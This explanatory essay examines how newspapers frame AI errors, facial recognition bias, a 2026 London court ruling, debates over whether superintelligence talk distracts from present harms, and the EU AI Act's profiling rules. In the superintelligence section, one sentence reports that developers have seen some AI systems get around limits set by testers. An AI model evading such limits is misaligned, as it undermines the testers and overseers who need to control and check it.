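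Charlie Beckett, who directs a journalism think tank at the London School of Economics, also thinks journalists need to know more about AI. In a comment printed with the Italian study, he blames the technology industry for much of the utopian and dystopian talk about AI, but says increasingly ideological activists also contribute to it. If he is right, a reporter who calls a campaigner to get a correction to the industry's extreme claims may get another extreme claim instead.

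Even reporters with time and knowledge can fail to get the facts. Christides, an investigative journalist, told iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism outlet, that companies and public institutions block access to information about the algorithms that monitor migrants. Much of his team's work has depended on whistleblowers and reporting on the ground, and few daily newspapers can afford to work this way on every story.

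### Why the voices are missing

Barassi and Patra write that newspapers "excluded" civil society, which suggests that editors kept campaigners out. Their study can't show this because it analysed published articles, not the editorial decisions behind them. Political bias alone doesn't convincingly explain why civil society voices were missing, since Carrer and Chiusi found the same absence in all four Italian newspapers, which range from left to right.

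Deadlines explain the prominence of industry well, because a reporter with two hours will use the source who is already on the phone. Lack of expertise explains why that source's claims go unchallenged. It explains the absence of patients and claimants less well, since asking a patient what happened takes less technical knowledge than checking a company's accuracy figures. Finding out that software was involved at all is harder, and the patient may not know either.

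Campaigners' limited resources probably matter too. According to its *Annual report 2023* (2024), the European AI & Society Fund could support only one in 20 proposals for a programme of small grants. Systemic Justice's *Revisiting systemic (in)justices* (2025), which draws on conversations with 40 representatives of organisations, movements and collectives, describes people "working with few resources against huge odds". A group without a press officer will find it hard to answer a reporter within two hours. This evidence is indirect, since neither organisation measured how often campaigners contacted newspapers or how often newspapers replied.

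Italian coverage of copyright helps to separate these explanations. The newspapers generally described the risks of AI as distant and speculative, but they reported harm to copyright holders as already happening. Copyright is no simpler than facial recognition, and the reporters presumably had the same deadlines. But AI companies were using the newspapers' own work, so editors had a direct interest in the story and reporters had easy access to the injured party. This suggests that interest and access matter more than time or expertise, but it doesn't show whether interest or access matters more. To find out, a researcher would have to observe newsrooms and record what editors do with campaigners' calls and press releases.

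## What do the findings imply for the debate on governing AI?

The Human Error Project bases its argument about governance on the power of the press. In her announcement of the 2022 report, Barassi follows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in arguing that news media are central to symbolic power and help construct people's sense of reality. The technical-fix frame makes an error look temporary, as if readers only have to wait, while fatalist coverage makes it look unavoidable and protest seem pointless. Neither prompts readers to ask who should answer for a false face match, what the police owe the person they stopped, or whether they should be scanning faces at all. Barassi and Patra warn in their conference abstract, *AI errors, their human rights impacts and the role of mainstream media*, that this lack of critical responses can have profound implications for democracy.

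The 520 articles support only the part of this argument about news coverage. The team found both kinds of story in them and limited discussion of rights, but did not test whether the articles changed readers' minds or led politicians to act differently. Barassi and Patra rely on earlier research for the influence of the press on the public.

The claim about politics also has a counterexample in the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, in the middle of the period when the team found so much resignation in news coverage, and the EU adopted it three years later. Different coverage might have led to a stricter law, but the project has no evidence on that.

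Other research offers some evidence that frames affect readers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damaged mental health. But a worried reader may still prefer a better algorithm to a ban. To test the project's argument, researchers would have to show people the same false match in two frames and ask which remedy they favour.

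### Coexisting with biased technology

In their article on health, Barassi and Patra argue that people need to learn to coexist with biased technologies rather than fix them or find solutions, because anything humans make will be biased. This sounds like the resignation that the team criticises in newspapers. A more charitable reading is that people should plan for errors. For example, a hospital that expects its software to misjudge some patients can compare results across groups and make second opinions easy to get. Barassi's remark about AI technologies at the project's 2024 conference, "We cannot rely on them," fits this reading.

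But a hospital that plans for errors can also fix some of them. Aeroplanes are human-made and will never be perfectly safe, yet investigators have made crashes rare by removing one cause after another. We can't infer how much bias will remain from the fact that some always will.

The University of St.Gallen's *When Machines Fail Us* (2024) describes a case from the same conference. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, took an online exam with software that watched students through their webcams for signs of cheating. It displayed "No face found" until she shone a lamp at her face, and she had to keep the lamp on throughout the exam. Better face detection would have spared her the lamp but would not have settled whether a university should watch students through their webcams. The speakers disagreed about remedies too. Lorna Goulden, an entrepreneur, thought more technology could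 solve the problem, such as tools that give people more control over their data. Luca Zorloni, a journalist at Wired, wanted a legal duty to publish algorithms with a major influence on the public sphere.

### What better facial recognition changes

Facial recognition offers strong evidence that developers can measure and reduce errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reviews tests by NIST, the US standards institute. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate fell to a third in comparisons of two good frontal photographs and to a fifth in searches of a large mugshot gallery. In the two-photograph comparisons, the best system in January 2025 missed about one in 800 true matches when set to accept one false match in 33,000 comparisons.

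Some of the disagreement about whether bias is inevitable comes from two meanings of the word. The Federation defines bias as a higher error rate for some groups than for the general population, which can shrink and could in principle reach zero. The project's definition includes the values that people build into any system, so it regards bias as impossible to eliminate.

Even in the narrower sense, the gaps remain large. Among the ten best systems, the false-match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. Some companies narrowed their gaps within two or three years of their first test, but at others the gaps stayed the same or grew. The Federation concludes that developers can't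 yet eliminate the gaps.

Falling error rates don't guarantee fewer errors, because police and shops may use a better system more often. The expected number of false matches is *N* × *e*, where *N* is the number of searches and *e* is the rate of false matches per search. If a new version cuts *e* to a third and the police then run five times as many searches, they will wrongly flag about 67% more people. Street cameras also produce worse photographs than those in most tests. A system that had done best on mugshots missed about one true match in 500 on them, but about one in 30 when it compared photographs from a kiosk with visa photographs.

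Having people check the results, the safeguard that many journalists in the project's sample favoured, is weaker than it sounds. Facial recognition software often recognises faces better than people do, and it tends to make mistakes on hard cases that people also get wrong. People are worse at recognising faces from races other than their own. New York's police treat a match only as a lead for further investigation, yet they wrongly arrested Trevis Williams after the software matched him and the victim picked him out of a set of photographs. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

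Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Even with error-free software, the company would have watched some communities much more closely than others. The Federation leaves mass surveillance outside its analysis, but it concludes that policymakers must decide where facial recognition is not legitimate, and must govern imperfect systems now. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant, while San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. The Federation's position is close to the charitable reading of coexistence, except that the Federation also wants developers to keep reducing the errors.

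### What the London court decided

A British ruling in April 2026 shows that a legal case, too, can easily leave out the question of legitimacy. In February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court and lost.

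The summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) shows that the judges had a narrow question to decide. They considered whether the London force's policy was clear and predictable enough, and limited officers' discretion enough, to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. They found that it met this standard. The policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal had faulted the South Wales force for lacking clear criteria on whom to list and where to deploy. The London force met that objection with more detailed rules, much as a developer can answer a complaint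 about error rates with a better model.

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the police's statutory equality duty. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the technology's merits for policing, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes their finding that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The court also reviewed only the policy dating from September 2024, not the earlier one under which officers had stopped Thompson.

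On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow. Journalists would be reading too much into the ruling if they took it as proof that the cameras are fair.

### Does talk of superintelligence hide present harms?

Di Salvo described another way that present errors can be overlooked. In his 2023 essay on AI and journalism, he wrote that entrepreneurs and policymakers tend to treat AI as an alien superpower. In his view, this hides AI's present effects behind "longtermist claims", which give great weight to the distant future, and "entirely speculative" fears for human existence. He added that a conscious, potentially hostile superintelligence exists only in science fiction and probably always will. These are his views and not findings from the 520 articles.

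His prediction now looks much less likely to hold. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, and many now carry out long tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. Developers have also reported that some systems got around limits testers had set. Keeping control of AI systems is no longer a problem only in science fiction, though none of this amounts to a conscious or hostile superintelligence.

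Di Salvo could be wrong about superintelligence and still be right that talking about it distracts from current harms, since a real future danger can draw attention away from a present one. This worry was already common, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reports it too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes part of the causal explanation, arguing that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment in AI, which then led to more concern about existential risk. It accepts that some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

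Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three preregistered survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

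The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

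In the second study, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold for significance. The third study found no such drop, but it included only Americans, so it could not show whether the British participants accounted for the earlier result.

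These experiments count against the idea that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about biased software. But Di Salvo worries mainly about public debate, which the experiments can't measure. If an editor runs a story on superintelligence instead of one on welfare software, readers never see the second story, and an experiment that supplies the headlines can't detect that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding and regulators' attention. Hoes is also cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

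### What the AI Act does about profiling

The EU's AI Act covers both present and future risks, but its rules start at different times. Bans on some forms of profiling took effect in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed that August. Most of the rules for the kinds of profiling the Act permits have yet to take effect. The official explanation for this delay is late technical standards, rather than the distraction Di Salvo feared. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies need, and had published only one by October 2026.

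The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, several of which concern profiling, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics. But a shop may still use emotion recognition, as a high-risk system. The crime-prediction ban covers only assessments of individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it doesn't cover software that sends officers to particular districts, like the kind Scharenberg and Di Salvo describe.

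The Act also bans live facial recognition by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. London permits some of the same uses, so neither place has the outright ban that some campaigners want. In the EU, the legislature wrote the exceptions and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use, whereas the police in London wrote the policy and authorise deployments themselves.

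The Act comes closer to addressing the project's concerns when it deals with permitted profiling, such as CV sorting and credit scoring. Systems on its list of sensitive uses always count as high-risk if they profile people. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They must state who is likely to be affected and what they will do if harm occurs. A private employer that screens applicants does not have to make this assessment. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some harmful decisions, which partly answers the project's complaint about unaccountability.

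The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, including the rights assessments, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. When the rights assessments begin, organisations will be able to reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. The same regulation already lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The EU has therefore provided a legal basis for a technical fix well before requiring organisations to assess the effects of AI on people's rights.

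Stefania Milan, a professor of critical data studies who spoke at the project's conference, called for strong regulation, ethical guidelines and public awareness of AI's weaknesses. The 2026 regulation instead weakened the requirement for staff awareness. Organisations previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they only have to support that knowledge. According to Experientia's *The human error of Artificial Intelligence*, Barassi argues that no boundary remains between consumer data collected for advertising and citizen data used to decide people's access to rights. This creates a difficulty for the Act, which classifies systems by their use. An advertising profile may face few of its rules until someone uses it to judge a loan application.

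Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were largely cosmetic and bought time without solving the problem. For people whom banks and employers profile, the delay may matter more than she suggests, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by August 2030, but a private bank that buys a credit-scoring system before December 2027 could keep using it under the old rules with no such deadline.
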